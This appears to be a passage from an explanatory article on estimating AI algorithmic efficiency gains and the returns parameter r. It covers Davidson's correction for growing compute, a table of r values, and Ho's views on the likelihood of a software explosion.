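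Davidson, who works at Forethought and led the 2023 survey of post-training enhancements, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is much smaller. He guesses that AI companies measure efficiency over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain looks about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

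| Measured efficiency gain per year | Correction for growing compute | *r*, with inputs growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | 0.68 |
| 10× | None | 1.43 |
| 10× | Ratio from Gundlach and colleagues | 0.73 |
| 10× | Ratio from Davidson's example | 1.09 |

Davidson's correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models. The 2025 methods already include the transformer and any advantage it has gained from earlier growth in compute, so a yearly comparison doesn't credit that advantage to new research. His argument is sound for yearly comparisons, but it doesn't justify estimates of *r* based on public studies that compare models many years apart, and Ho's tenfold rate comes largely from public evidence.

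Thinking time also complicates forecasts of a software explosion, which requires many AI researchers running on a fixed number of chips. If part of the tenfold gain comes from models that write ten times as many tokens per answer, the same chips can run only about a tenth as many researchers, unless each token takes less compute. Ho notes that the number of AI researchers depends on inference efficiency, which is separate from the training efficiency he estimates. The merged category is therefore least suitable for forecasting a software explosion, even though that is its most common use in forecasting.

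Ho now considers a software explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, though he doesn't think the need for compute rules it out. He puts the chance of something as extreme as five OOMs of software progress in a year at about 15%. One reason for his uncertainty is that the compute bottleneck may matter less for gains from better data. AI researchers might get far just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. Forecasters who count those gains as unhobbling rather than efficiency would exclude this route from *r*.

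Davidson asks AI companies to publish the numbers in his calculation. In his example, the extra training run would take a third as much compute as the 2026 model. A company that already keeps scaling curves for its methods might not need a new run.
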